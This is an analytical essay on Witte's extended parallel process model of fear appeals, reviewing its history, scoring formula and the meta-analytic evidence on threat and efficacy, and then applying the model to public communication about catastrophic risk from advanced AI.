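# Witte's extended parallel process model and the communication of AI risk

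## How Witte's model explains why frightening messages succeed or fail

The extended parallel process model (EPPM) is a theory of how people respond to frightening messages. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, published it in 1992, and it has since been applied to HIV, skin cancer, tractor accidents, hearing loss in coal miners and many other hazards. Witte holds that frightened people protect themselves when they believe they can respond effectively. When they see a grave danger and no way to avert it, they manage their fear instead, by putting the subject out of mind, denying the danger or turning against whoever raised it. This problem is acute for public warnings about advanced AI, because one person acting alone can do little about the danger.

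A fear appeal is a message that stresses a serious and likely harm to persuade people to take a recommended action. Worthington's *Fear Appeals* gives the example of a university notice about icy sidewalks, which warns that falls cause more than 1,500 deaths a year and advises students to wear ice cleats. A student in Florida may agree that such falls are serious but ignore the notice because Florida has no ice. A student in Alaska has reason to read on, and must then judge whether cleats prevent falls and whether they can afford a pair.

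In this literature, threat is a feature of the message and fear is an effect on the person who receives it (Shen and Dillard, 2014, *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*). A threatening message does not always cause fear. In one study that Shen and Dillard cite, for example, only about two thirds of the HIV announcements that took the form of fear appeals frightened anyone.

### Conflicting results before 1992

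Psychologists had been testing fear appeals for almost forty years before Witte's paper, with conflicting results. In the best-known early experiment, published in 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave people messages about dental hygiene with a low, moderate or high level of threat, each with specific advice on how to avoid the harm (Rosenthal, 1997, *A new perspective on the relation between fear and persuasion*). Right after the message, the high-threat group worried most about their teeth. A week later, that group had changed its attitudes and habits least, and the low-threat group had changed most.

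Other experiments had the opposite result. For instance, a more frightening message about seat belts changed people's attitudes more. In a 1966 study by Leventhal and Watts, a more frightening message made smokers more likely to cut down on cigarettes but less likely to get a chest X-ray. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984) describes a further group of experiments in which the amount of fear made no difference.

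Janis proposed in 1967 that persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls. People who feel little fear dismiss the warning, those who feel a moderate amount become alert and look for a remedy, and those who feel a great deal resort to denial and rationalisation. He allowed the most persuasive level of fear to vary with the topic, the situation and the person, which produced a family of inverted-U curves. Rosenthal objects that a theory with so many unspecified variables is hard to evaluate.

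In 1970, Howard Leventhal distinguished two processes by which people respond to frightening messages. In danger control, they treat the threat as a problem and look for ways to avert it. In fear control, they attend to their own distress and try to reduce it, which can keep them from following the message's advice. Both can run at once, which is why they are called "parallel". But Leventhal did not specify when one would dominate the other, and Boster and Mongeau conclude that his model allows every possible outcome of an experiment and is therefore unfalsifiable.

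*A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (Rogers, 1975) offered a rival to both accounts. It traced people's motivation to protect themselves to three judgements: how bad the harm is, how likely it is if they do nothing, and whether an available response would work. In this first version the judgements multiply, so if any of them is zero, there is no motivation. The theory explains why messages succeed better than it explains why they fail. It predicts that a person who thinks the remedy useless will do nothing, but it does not explain why a frightening message should leave people further from its advice than a mild one.

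Witte (1992) set out to fill this gap in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*. Existing theories could explain the experiments in which persuasion rose steadily with threat, but not the curved results or the "boomerang" results, in which a message drove people away from what it recommended. Witte kept Leventhal's two processes, used Rogers's account of how people judge a threat and its remedy to explain acceptance, and took from Janis the idea that fear can turn people away. The paper added explicit propositions about how threat and efficacy combine, and therefore about when each process should dominate.

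### Two appraisals and three outcomes

A person who encounters a frightening message first appraises the threat. Perceived threat has two parts: severity, which is how serious the person thinks the harm is, and susceptibility, which is how likely they think it is to reach them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, the appraisal ends and the person does not respond.

In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) illustrates this outcome with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office urged some 80 million households to test their homes. Testing was simple and cheap, the remedy was fairly easy, and no industry stood to lose from it. Few people responded. Most thought their own home had less radon than average and underestimated how dangerous the gas was.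 People who thought radon was a likely problem in their own home were more inclined to test, which suggests that most people's perceived threat was too low for the easy remedy to matter.

If the threat seems serious and close, the person then appraises efficacy. Perceived efficacy also has two parts: response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. A message can give reasons for both beliefs. When it gives none, people rely on their experience and existing beliefs, so a warning without advice does not necessarily make them feel helpless. For example, people who have used sunscreen for years can draw on that experience when a warning about sun exposure doesn't mention sunscreen.

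How people respond to a threat they feel at risk from depends on whether they believe they can prevent it. In Witte's skin cancer example, a person who feels at risk and trusts sunscreen to prevent the disease plans to wear it at the beach. This response is called danger control, and it shows up as changes in attitude, intention or behaviour. Another person feels equally at risk but believes that nothing will help, or that it is too late for them, so they resolve to stop thinking about skin cancer because the thought is too frightening. This is fear control, which can take the form of defensive avoidance (turning away from a subject because it is frightening), denial, or reactance (rejecting a message because it feels manipulative). Witte expects each process to crowd out the other, so that someone who is denying the risk of AIDS, for example, does not ask a partner to use a condom.

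Witte condenses this into the rule that threat determines the strength of the response and efficacy determines its kind. A more alarming message should make the sunscreen user more careful and the fatalist more determined to avoid the subject. In the 1995 chapter, low threat produces no response, regardless of efficacy. Witte later relaxed this slightly. According to The Communication Initiative's *Use of Fear Appeals in Public Health Campaigns and in Patient/Provider Encounters*, a summary for practitioners, people who perceive low threat and high efficacy may take some protective action, though without much motivation.

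Fear has a smaller role in the model than the title of the 1992 paper might suggest. Thoughts about threat and efficacy lead people to accept a message, while fear leads them to reject it. Fear can help danger control only indirectly, by making the threat seem greater to people whose efficacy is already high. On the model's twentieth anniversary, Witte admitted that its "major flaw" was a "heavy focus on cognition" (quoted in Han, 2016, *The Fear Management Model*).

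### The critical point

The rule about strength and kind does not cover efficacy that is neither high nor low, and a person who feels able to cope with a modest danger may not feel able to cope with a larger one. Witte therefore supposes that people weigh efficacy against threat, deliberately or automatically. Danger control dominates while perceived efficacy is greater than perceived threat. At the critical point, perceived threat begins to exceed perceived efficacy and fear control takes over.

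Witte plots the consequences as three curves, with threat increasing from left to right. For people with high efficacy, the curve keeps rising because threat never overtakes efficacy. The more serious the danger, the readier they are to act. People with low efficacy reach the critical point immediately, and more threat only makes them more avoidant and resentful. For people with moderate efficacy, acceptance rises with threat until the danger suddenly looks insurmountable. The curve then bends as they give up on averting the danger and start managing their fear.

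The curves cover the results that had puzzled earlier researchers. The rising line matches the experiments in which more threat meant more persuasion, the falling line matches the boomerang effects, and the curve that rises and then falls is Janis's inverted U. But this flexibility carries a risk that Witte's predecessors had also run into. If a researcher measures efficacy loosely, or only after seeing the results, some curve will fit any outcome. The model is testable only to the extent that researchers can predict which side of the critical point a person will be on. Han notes that researchers have never measured the model's two thresholds, the level of threat that starts the efficacy appraisal and the level that moves people into fear control.

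Shen and Dillard point out that a curve can describe either how one person changes as fear rises and falls or how people who feel more fear differ from those who feel less, and that theorists have often confused the two. Nearly all experiments compare different people. Pooled data from these experiments show no downturn at high levels of fear, but they cannot show what happens within one person over time. Shen and Dillard reanalysed a study of a flu vaccination message that had measured fear repeatedly, and found that fear did follow a curve within individuals and that the curve predicted persuasion. This finding gives some support to Janis's older intuition, but it does not test Witte's critical point, which concerns the balance of threat and efficacy.

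### A formula for locating the critical point

Witte's 1995 chapter offers a way to estimate in advance which process dominates. Researchers ask people how severe and likely a threat is, and how effective and feasible the recommended response is. They then calculate a "discriminating value":

discriminating value = Z(perceived efficacy) − Z(perceived threat)

Z is a standardised score, the number of standard deviations a person is above or below the sample's average. A positive result predicts danger control, a negative one predicts fear control, and zero marks the critical point.

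The formula comes with two worked examples about AIDS and condoms, with answers on scales from 1 to 7. In the first, an imaginary person answers 6 and 5 on susceptibility and 7 and 4 on severity, for a threat total of 22. The person's answers are 2 and 1 on response efficacy and 3 and 1 on self-efficacy, for an efficacy total of 7. Subtracting threat from efficacy gives 7 − 22 = −15, so Witte predicts fear control. In the second example, the threat answers are the same, but the efficacy answers are 6, 5, 7 and 5. The result is 23 − 22 = +1, so the prediction is danger control.

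These cases depart from the formula by subtracting raw totals instead of standardised scores, and the two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the first person, who scored 7 for efficacy and 22 for threat, belongs to a class that averages 6 for efficacy and 24 for threat, with a standard deviation of 2 on each. This person is half a standard deviation above average on efficacy and one standard deviation below average on threat. The discriminating value is 0.5 − (−1) = +1.5, so the formula places the person in danger control, whereas Witte's arithmetic places them in fear control.

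Standardised scores average zero in any sample, so the difference between two sets of them does too. In most samples, about half the people will get a positive value and half a negative one, whether the audience as a whole is confident or desperate. The sign shows only how a person compares with the rest of the sample, so it cannot show that a whole audience feels helpless, which is often what a campaigner most wants to know.

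Witte's later tool for practitioners, the Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale, returns to raw totals. People rate six statements on efficacy and six on threat from 1 to 5, and their score is the efficacy total minus the threat total. In the example that The Communication Initiative prints, 15 − 19 = −4, which indicates fear control. An entire audience can score below zero on this scale. Subtracting the totals assumes that one point of efficacy offsets exactly one point of threat, but Witte's summary gives no argument for that. Han thinks standardising does not solve this problem either, because efficacy and threat are qualitatively different and subtracting one from the other makes no sense in any units.

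Others have tried to repair or replace the formula. Xie, Siponen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Dominant Mediator in EPPM*, describe a 2021 variant by Chen and colleagues that replaces perceived threat with measured fear and weights each term by how well it predicts the motivation to protect oneself. Xie and colleagues reject both the original formula and the variant because sorting people into two groups by two scores ignores everything else that affects their behavior. They instead surveyed experienced home users of anti-malware software and estimated how much of the link between perceived threat and the intention to keep using the software ran through fear and how much through efficacy. The path through efficacy was considerably larger (0.172 against 0.038). Fear also made people slightly more willing to protect themselves, whereas Witte predicted that it would lead to avoidance.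 However, a computer virus is a mild threat, and a survey at a single moment cannot establish causation.

### Two pilot studies of AIDS messages

Witte tried out the standardised formula in two small studies of American students. In both, the students read a message about AIDS that combined text from a public health brochure, the story of a fictional patient, photographs and a passage on how well condoms work. They then answered questions about threat, efficacy and their reactions. The first study had 40 participants. The second had 146, all sexually active, and none was in a long-term monogamous relationship. Six weeks later, 115 of them returned to report on their behaviour.

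Witte then split each sample by the sign of the discriminating value, which gave groups of 20 (positive) and 19 (negative) in the first study, and 78 and 67 in the second. Standardised scores tend to produce near-even splits like these, so the group sizes don't show how many students felt helpless. Witte's results are below. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

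| Average score | Study 1, positive | Study 1, negative | p | Study 2, positive | Study 2, negative | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to condoms | 5.06 | 4.24 | < 0.05 | 5.59 | 5.08 | < 0.05 |
| Intention to use condoms | 5.15 | 4.70 | 0.21 | 5.68 | 5.64 | 0.41 |
| Safer sex, reported after six weeks | – | – | – | 3.96 | 3.63 | 0.26 |
| Defensive avoidance | 1.77 | 2.36 | < 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.26 | 0.34 |
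| Dismissing the message as overblown | – | – | – | 2.39 | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Feeling manipulated | 2.99 | 3.53 | 0.096 | 2.40 | 2.53 | 0.47 |

Nine of the ten differences go in the direction Witte predicted, but only three are statistically significant. In the exception, students with positive values were more inclined to dismiss the message as overblown. Witte suggests that people who already protect themselves may see little need for another warning, so dismissing a message may not always be a sign of fear. Witte calls the results preliminary and the statistical support weak, and asks readers to give more weight to the pattern of averages than to the significance tests.

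Even the significant results need careful interpretation. In the second study, Witte measured attitudes by asking whether condoms were "effective" and "safe", which nearly repeats the response efficacy questions used to form the groups, so some difference in attitude was almost certain to appear. Witte also did not randomly assign students to feel capable or helpless. They arrived with those beliefs, and although the analysis adjusted for factors such as their number of partners, other differences between the groups could explain the results.

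Defensive avoidance is even harder to measure. Witte notes that people who are avoiding a threat will not know they are doing so, which makes it difficult to ask them about it. In the first study, students reported whether their first instinct on reading the message was to want to protect themselves from AIDS or not to want to. Their answers may show a lack of danger control rather than avoidance. The second study added a question about wanting to think about AIDS. The answers were then less consistent with one another, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Witte did check the measure against a memory test and a thought-listing task, which both depend less on self-knowledge.

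Later evidence has also only partly supported the model's account of fear control. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021), a test of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that danger control worked as expected. Perceived threat predicted fear, fear and self-efficacy predicted the intention to act, and intention predicted later behaviour. People with low efficacy also showed more fear control, as Witte would expect. But more frightened people showed no more fear control than others, and on some measures they showed less. These results fit better with a model in which avoidance comes from a sense of helplessness than with one in which it comes from fear.

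### Matching the message to the audience

Witte's practical advice depends on whether the audience is in fear control or danger control. People in fear control already feel as much threat as they can bear, so the message should concentrate on the remedy and leave out the danger. People in danger control need reminders of the threat to stay motivated, along with efficacy information to keep that motivation directed at the danger. Witte uses "efficacy information" to mean an explanation of how to carry out the recommended action, help with any obstacles, and evidence that the action works.

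The advice is easiest to follow in a clinic, where a nurse can ask one patient twelve questions and then choose what to say. A poster or newspaper article reaches people in both states, and a reminder of the threat that keeps one reader motivated may, if Witte is right, push another further into avoidance. Efficacy information is the only content Witte prescribes for both groups, so including it is the safest choice for a communicator who cannot tell them apart.

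## What the meta-analyses found about fear and efficacy

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two hypotheses about fear appeals that contain no efficacy information. The strong efficacy hypothesis is that they drive people away from the recommended action, leaving them less protected than if they had never seen the warning. The weak hypothesis is that they persuade fewer people than appeals with efficacy information, and may have little or no effect, but do no harm. If the strong hypothesis is right, someone who has to warn of a danger without a good remedy to offer might do better to keep quiet.

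Researchers have tried to settle the question with meta-analyses, which pool many experiments to estimate an average effect. Most report d, the difference between two group means measured in standard deviations. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A positive d means people who saw the more frightening message moved further towards its advice than a comparison group, which saw a milder message or none. A negative d means the message backfired.

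### More fear, more persuasion and more defensiveness

Witte and Mike Allen drew on more than a hundred articles for *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), one of the largest early meta-analyses. They found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. A shortened French translation, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), gives the effect sizes as correlations. The strength of the fear appeal correlated at 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions and 0.15 with behaviour, equivalent to a d between 0.2 and 0.3.

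Stronger fear appeals also made people more defensive. Their correlation with avoidance, denial and reactance was 0.20, larger than any of their correlations with persuasion. People who responded more defensively were less likely to follow the advice (−0.18), and messages with weaker efficacy information produced slightly more defensiveness (−0.11). These results fit Witte's distinction between danger control and fear control. Attitudes, intentions and behaviour still improved on average, so the results don't show that fear appeals backfire.

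Witte and Allen then sorted messages into four groups by whether threat and efficacy were high or low. Messages high in both persuaded people most, as nearly every theory predicted. But messages with high threat and low efficacy also did better than messages low in both, which they had not expected, because that combination should lead to fear control. They also found no significant interaction. Threat and efficacy each made messages more persuasive, and the effect of one did not clearly depend on the level of the other.

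This test was weak. Witte and Allen suspect that it included too few studies to detect an interaction. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point out that it was a standard analysis of variance (ANOVA), not the meta-analytic kind, which gives more weight to studies that measure their effects more precisely. They add that a "high efficacy" message could contain response efficacy information, self-efficacy information or both. Witte and Allen nevertheless gave campaigners stricter advice than their results supported, writing that strong fear appeals work only when equally strong efficacy messages accompany them, and may otherwise boomerang. In their own comparison of the two low-efficacy groups, the strong fear appeals tended to persuade people more than the weak ones did.

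### Six studies and 248 samples

In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok thought that earlier meta-analyses had pooled the wrong experiments. If threat works only in combination with efficacy, an experiment has to vary both, so that researchers can compare the effect of threat on people with high and low efficacy. The three also required a measure of behaviour, which excluded experiments that measured only attitudes or intentions. One of them wrote on the blog Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviewers had not selected studies rigorously enough, and that this might be why theory and evidence seemed to disagree.

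Six studies met these criteria. In them, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Witte and Allen had failed to find this interaction. Peters and colleagues conclude that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy. But the studies found that threat had no effect when efficacy was low, as the weak hypothesis predicts, and not that it did harm.

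Tannenbaum and colleagues instead included as many experiments as they could. They accepted any that varied how much fear the messages depicted and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, which gave them 248 samples from 127 articles and 27,372 people. The average effect was 0.29. It was 0.43 for fear appeals with an efficacy statement (92 samples) and 0.21 for those without one (154 samples).

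The second figure tests the strong hypothesis, which predicts a negative number. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.13 to 0.29. On average, fear appeals without efficacy statements still moved people slightly in the intended direction, and those with efficacy statements had about twice the effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues examined many other features of the message, the advice and the audience, and found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

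They also tested whether a message can be too frightening. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, high fear did about as well as moderate fear (d = −0.05). The interval is wide, from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible. The researchers suggest that beyond some level, more fear may add nothing. Witte's critical point implies that more fear can make a message less effective, at least for people whose efficacy is not high, but this test did not separate people by efficacy.

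The type of action recommended mattered about as much as the efficacy statement. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they asked for something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 when they asked for something people must keep doing, such as exercising. However, this comparison, like the one between messages with and without efficacy statements, is between different experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on one-time actions may differ from the others in some other way that explains the gap.

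### What the averages hide

Tannenbaum and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the variation in the results they pooled reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The average effect of 0.21 could therefore combine large benefits for some audiences with harm to others.

Some experiments do seem to support the strong hypothesis. Smalec and Klingle (2000) studied messages urging people with bulimia to seek help. In the high-efficacy version, the speaker said this would be easy because they only had to talk to someone who was there to help. In the low-efficacy version, the speaker said it would probably be hard to admit the problem to a stranger. More threat made people much more likely to seek help with the high-efficacy version (d = 1.40) and less likely with the low-efficacy version (d = −0.60). Self and Rogers (1990) and Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010) found similar reversals.

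Other experiments found no reversal. In the largest, by Duke and colleagues (2014), threat worked reasonably well without efficacy information and better with it. Chu (1966) found the same pattern, but efficacy information made a much bigger difference. In Wong and Cappella (2009), threat had no effect without efficacy information. In Ordoñana and colleagues (2009), who studied tetanus vaccination, efficacy information made little difference. The figures below come from the data that Tannenbaum and colleagues list for each sample.

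| Experiment | Effect of threat with low or no efficacy (people) | Effect of threat with high efficacy (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Smalec and Klingle | −0.60 (22) | 1.40 (22) |
| Self and Rogers | −0.55 (42) | 0.64 (42) |
| Smerecnik and Ruiter | −0.19 (30) | 0.76 (30) |
| Wong and Cappella | −0.01 (277) | 0.81 (278) |
| Chu | 0.36 (240) | 1.71 (231) |
| Duke and colleagues | 0.41 (1,540) | 0.67 (970) |
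| Ordoñana and colleagues | 0.59 (45) | 0.52 (47) |

The reversals come from the smallest experiments. If Smalec and Klingle's 22 people were split evenly between the two threat levels, the 95% confidence interval around −0.60 runs from about −1.5 to 0.3, so the true effect could be zero. The same calculation for Self and Rogers gives an interval that just includes zero. In both experiments, the evidence for a gap between low and high efficacy is much stronger than the evidence that threat did harm.

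Messages with efficacy statements have sometimes backfired too, so a missing statement can't explain every backfire. Witte and Morrison (1995) tested AIDS messages on high school students and teenagers in juvenile detention. The messages explained that condoms work and are easy to use, but the more threatening version still did worse (d = −0.32, 122 people). The message that put smokers off chest X-rays in Leventhal and Watts's 1966 experiment (d = −1.57) also included an efficacy statement.

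A deeper problem with using such averages to test Witte's model is that the model concerns what people believe about their ability to respond, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues coded what the message contained. Since people can draw on their own experience when a warning offers no advice, the 154 samples without efficacy statements probably include many people whose perceived efficacy was high. Their average shows that leaving out the advice is usually harmless, but not what happens to people convinced that nothing will help.

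Bigsby and Albarracín come closer to testing this. They separated messages that merely lacked efficacy information from messages that cast doubt on the remedy, for example by stating that HIV infection is possible even with a condom. Fear appeals had a small positive effect even when the message cast doubt on whether the recommended action works (d = 0.23, 17 comparisons). When it cast doubt on both the action and the reader's ability to carry it out, the effect was 0.17 (8 comparisons). The strong hypothesis most clearly predicts a negative effect in these cases, but the average effect was not negative.

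Bigsby and Albarracín are cautious about this result because there were so few studies. Citing Lucy Popova's 2012 review of the model, they suggest that researchers seldom try to lower people's sense of efficacy because doing so is considered unethical. They also suspect that some researchers wrote more persuasive messages for the high-fear groups, which would make fear look more helpful than it is.

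### Whether people need to hear that they can do it

In 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals had a larger effect when they included response efficacy information, but not when they included self-efficacy information. The effect was 0.35 with evidence that the recommended action works and 0.18 without it. It was 0.29 with self-efficacy information and 0.31 without it.

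They checked this in a smaller set of 19 comparisons from experiments that varied both threat and efficacy information. Among people who saw a high-fear message, those who also received efficacy information did much better than those who received none or were discouraged (d = 0.79). This is close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found for efficacy under high threat. The effect was about the same whether the message covered response efficacy alone (0.73) or self-efficacy as well (0.81).

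Dropping self-efficacy from the model on this evidence would be premature. Only one experiment in the database, by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), varied self-efficacy and response efficacy information independently. It tried to persuade women to exercise, with 40 people in each comparison. According to the figures in Tannenbaum and colleagues, emphasising the women's risk had an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy message, −0.11 with a self-efficacy message, 0.75 with a response efficacy message and 1.22 with both. No theory of fear appeals predicts this pattern, and basing a new theory on it would be unwise.

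Another meta-analysis, by Sheeran and colleagues (2014), suggests that self-efficacy does matter when a campaign changes it. It covered attempts to raise people's sense of risk, including some that were not fear appeals. Those that also raised both self-efficacy and response efficacy had an extra effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that the self-efficacy messages in their data may have been too weak. Telling people that something is easy may do little to convince them that they can do it.

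### The dispute over using fear

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these findings about whether to use fear appeals. Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014), in *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, reviewed six meta-analyses and hold that the experimental evidence weighs against using threatening health information. A year later, Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals work in all but very few circumstances. In 2018, Kok, Ruiter, Peters and others accused supporters of fear appeals of ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence. Their article drew seven published replies, including one by White and Albarracín. Moussaoui and colleagues (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, note that institutions also disagree, with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favouring fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance considering them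 ineffective.

The sceptics' best argument is that an experiment that gives everyone the same efficacy information can show that threat works with that information, but not that it would work without it. More experiments of this kind make the average more precise but don't answer that question. Behaviour is also harder to change than stated intentions, and in the few studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, threat changed it only when efficacy was high.

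Tannenbaum's group can reply that six studies are a very small basis for telling health agencies to abandon a technique, especially when the average effect across more than 150 samples without efficacy statements is positive. They also analysed behaviour separately and found that messages stressing both the severity of a harm and people's susceptibility to it changed behaviour as well as attitudes and intentions, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.63. For messages that stressed severity alone, the interval for behaviour included zero.

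The sceptics have better study designs and Tannenbaum's group has far more data, but neither has shown that fear appeals without efficacy information backfire on average. They still disagree about whether such messages have a small benefit or none, and whether a small benefit would justify spending campaign money on them rather than on something else. Both sides accept that threatening messages do little for people who feel unable to act, unless the campaign also raises their efficacy.

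### Felt fear, captive audiences and health topics

The meta-analyses measure the effects of frightening messages more directly than the effects of fear. Only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis included a measure of fear. In those samples, the messages frightened people (d = 1.00), but they may also have aroused anger or disgust, which could account for some of the persuasion. Popova had already criticised researchers, in a review, for inferring that fear was responsible without measuring it, and Tannenbaum and colleagues agree that the mechanisms in Witte's model need more study.

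Threatening road safety messages can frighten people without clearly persuading them. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, found that such messages made people much more afraid (r = 0.64). But across the 27 driving samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was only 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

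Laboratory experiments are also poorly suited to detecting avoidance. Participants have agreed to sit through the message, whereas a television viewer can change the channel. Allen and Witte acknowledge that researchers don't know how often viewers do this. If the people who tune out are mainly those who would rather not hear a frightening message, most of these experiments would miss it.

Most experiments also show people a message only once. Three of the experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis compared single with repeated exposure, and in all three the results were worse with repetition. In one of them, Kirscht and Haefner's 1973 study, the effect on behaviour was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. Each figure is based on only about 30 people, so the decline could easily be chance, and Tannenbaum and colleagues did not analyse repetition as a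 factor.

The choice of topics is the greatest obstacle to applying these findings elsewhere. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín concerned health, where the person who takes the advice is usually the one it protects. The 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics had an average effect of 0.06, the smallest of any topic. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted changes in attitude, found a larger effect of 0.24 for such topics, but with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45. In an early experiment by Powell (1965), a threat to the listener's family was persuasive (d = 0.84) and a threat to the nation was not (d = 0.01), though each comparison had fewer than 30 people. Neither meta-analysis separated harms that people can avert alone from those they can avert only by acting together.

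## Applying the model to a danger that no individual can avert

Most of Witte's examples are dangers that people can reduce for themselves, but her 1995 chapter also covers nuclear accidents and other hazards that they cannot. She drew on research by Paul Slovic and colleagues, who found that the public judges risk along two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and out of control, and hazards are unfamiliar when they are new, hard to observe or slow to do harm. Witte proposed that dread roughly corresponds to perceived threat, and that unfamiliar hazards leave people with low perceived efficacy because they don't know what would protect them.

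| | Unfamiliar (low efficacy) | Familiar (high efficacy) |
|---|---|---|
| Dreaded (high threat) | Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste, nuclear fallout, DNA technology | Coal mining accidents, handguns, high construction, aviation |
| Common (low threat) | Water fluoridation, water chlorination, saccharin, oral contraceptives | Bicycles, home swimming pools, downhill skiing, boating |

Advanced AI was not on the list, but people who believe it could cause a catastrophe would probably put it with nuclear accidents and DNA technology, where Witte expects fear control. Those who have never taken the idea seriously would put it in the bottom row and ignore the warning, as most householders ignored radon.

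Witte admits that the two schemes don't match exactly. For example, Slovic's description of dread includes a perceived lack of control, which in Witte's terms is low efficacy. A hazard can therefore rank high on "threat" partly because people feel helpless about it.

After the Chernobyl disaster, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own countries' reactors were safe. Witte thinks they addressed the wrong perception. She cites a poll of people living near the French nuclear power stations at Chinon and Civaux, most of whom wanted something other than an estimate of the danger. In the poll, 11% wanted information about accident risks, 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if an accident happened, and 43% wanted information about preventing accidents and about the consequences of exposure to radiation.

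Much of what they asked for has no counterpart in the worst AI scenarios. Authorities can tell people near a reactor what to do once an accident has begun, but they would have no such advice to give if an AI system were powerful enough to kill everyone. Any efficacy information therefore has to be about prevention.

### The four perceptions

Severity is the easiest of the four to convey. When Witte pilot-tested her AIDS messages, nearly all the students rated the disease as extremely serious, whichever version they had read. To get any variation, she had to ask them to rank dying of AIDS against drowning, burning, torture and other deaths. Human extinction is even closer to the top of the scale, so describing it more vividly is unlikely to make it seem much more serious.

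Susceptibility works differently for AI than for skin cancer or icy pavements, because everyone shares the risk. What a reader has to judge is how likely the catastrophe is at all, and experts dispute this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book's proposals as worth serious consideration while doubting that AI is on course to cause extinction. His endorsement appears in the book's online supplement, in an essay by Soares, *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*

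The dispute over AI risk makes denial hard to identify. A smoker who calls a cancer warning overblown is wrong about the evidence, perhaps because of fear, but someone who says the same of an AI warning may have weighed the arguments and disagreed. Researchers who counted every dismissal of an AI warning as fear control would be assuming that the warning was correct.

Response efficacy depends on a chain of events. A person who writes to a legislator in favour of a pause in AI development has to believe that enough letters would persuade legislators, that legislators could bring about a pause, and that a pause would prevent the catastrophe. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the previous one succeeds, is left with a one-in-eight chance that all three succeed.

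Every link can be challenged. The book's campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, rejects bans in single countries because development would continue elsewhere, and calls for an international treaty instead. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, contains the objection that skilled political actors would use the public pressure for a treaty for their own ends. AI companies might, for example, set up a sham self-regulatory body and use it to shut down everyone's research but their own. Technical safety work might succeed without a treaty, but few readers can do such work, and readers who trust it may conclude that they can leave the problem to specialists.

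Self-efficacy may be higher than it first seems, because the actions that campaigners recommend are easy. ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, offers tools in *How You Can Help* for contacting lawmakers in one to three minutes. It is harder to believe that contacting them matters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* bluntly states the pessimistic view that most people can do nothing to change the course of AI development.

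Witte's scoring adds self-efficacy to response efficacy, so a person who finds emailing easy but pointless gets a middling score, although they have no reason to send the email. Rogers's original formula, which multiplied its terms, would at least have given a useless remedy a score of zero.

Even a reader who believes in the remedy may leave it to others. Unlike a condom, which protects the people who use it, a treaty would protect everyone, including those who did nothing to bring it about. Marchand and Diallo (2020), in *Environmental Protection*, draw the same contrast for climate change, arguing that one person's change of habits is usually enough to deal with a health threat, but that as many people as possible have to adopt an environmental measure.

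### Whether protest is fear control

Witte writes that people living beside a nuclear reactor might control their fear by denying that an accident could happen, ignoring the reactor, or reacting against it "through angry protests". She also mentions a grassroots activist who got involved for the sake of their children and stayed because they were angry, and treats this as an emotional reaction to feeling powerless.

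This classification conflicts with Witte's measure of reactance, which was whether people felt manipulated by the message, because a protester outside a reactor may believe the whole warning about it. Witte was writing for risk managers, who tend to see an angry crowd as a failure of communication. But closing a reactor does remove the danger of an accident there, so a protest with that aim should count as danger control by her definition.

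Protest can also work. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that more than a quarter of fossil fuel projects that met social resistance were cancelled, suspended or delayed, though some of them might have failed anyway.

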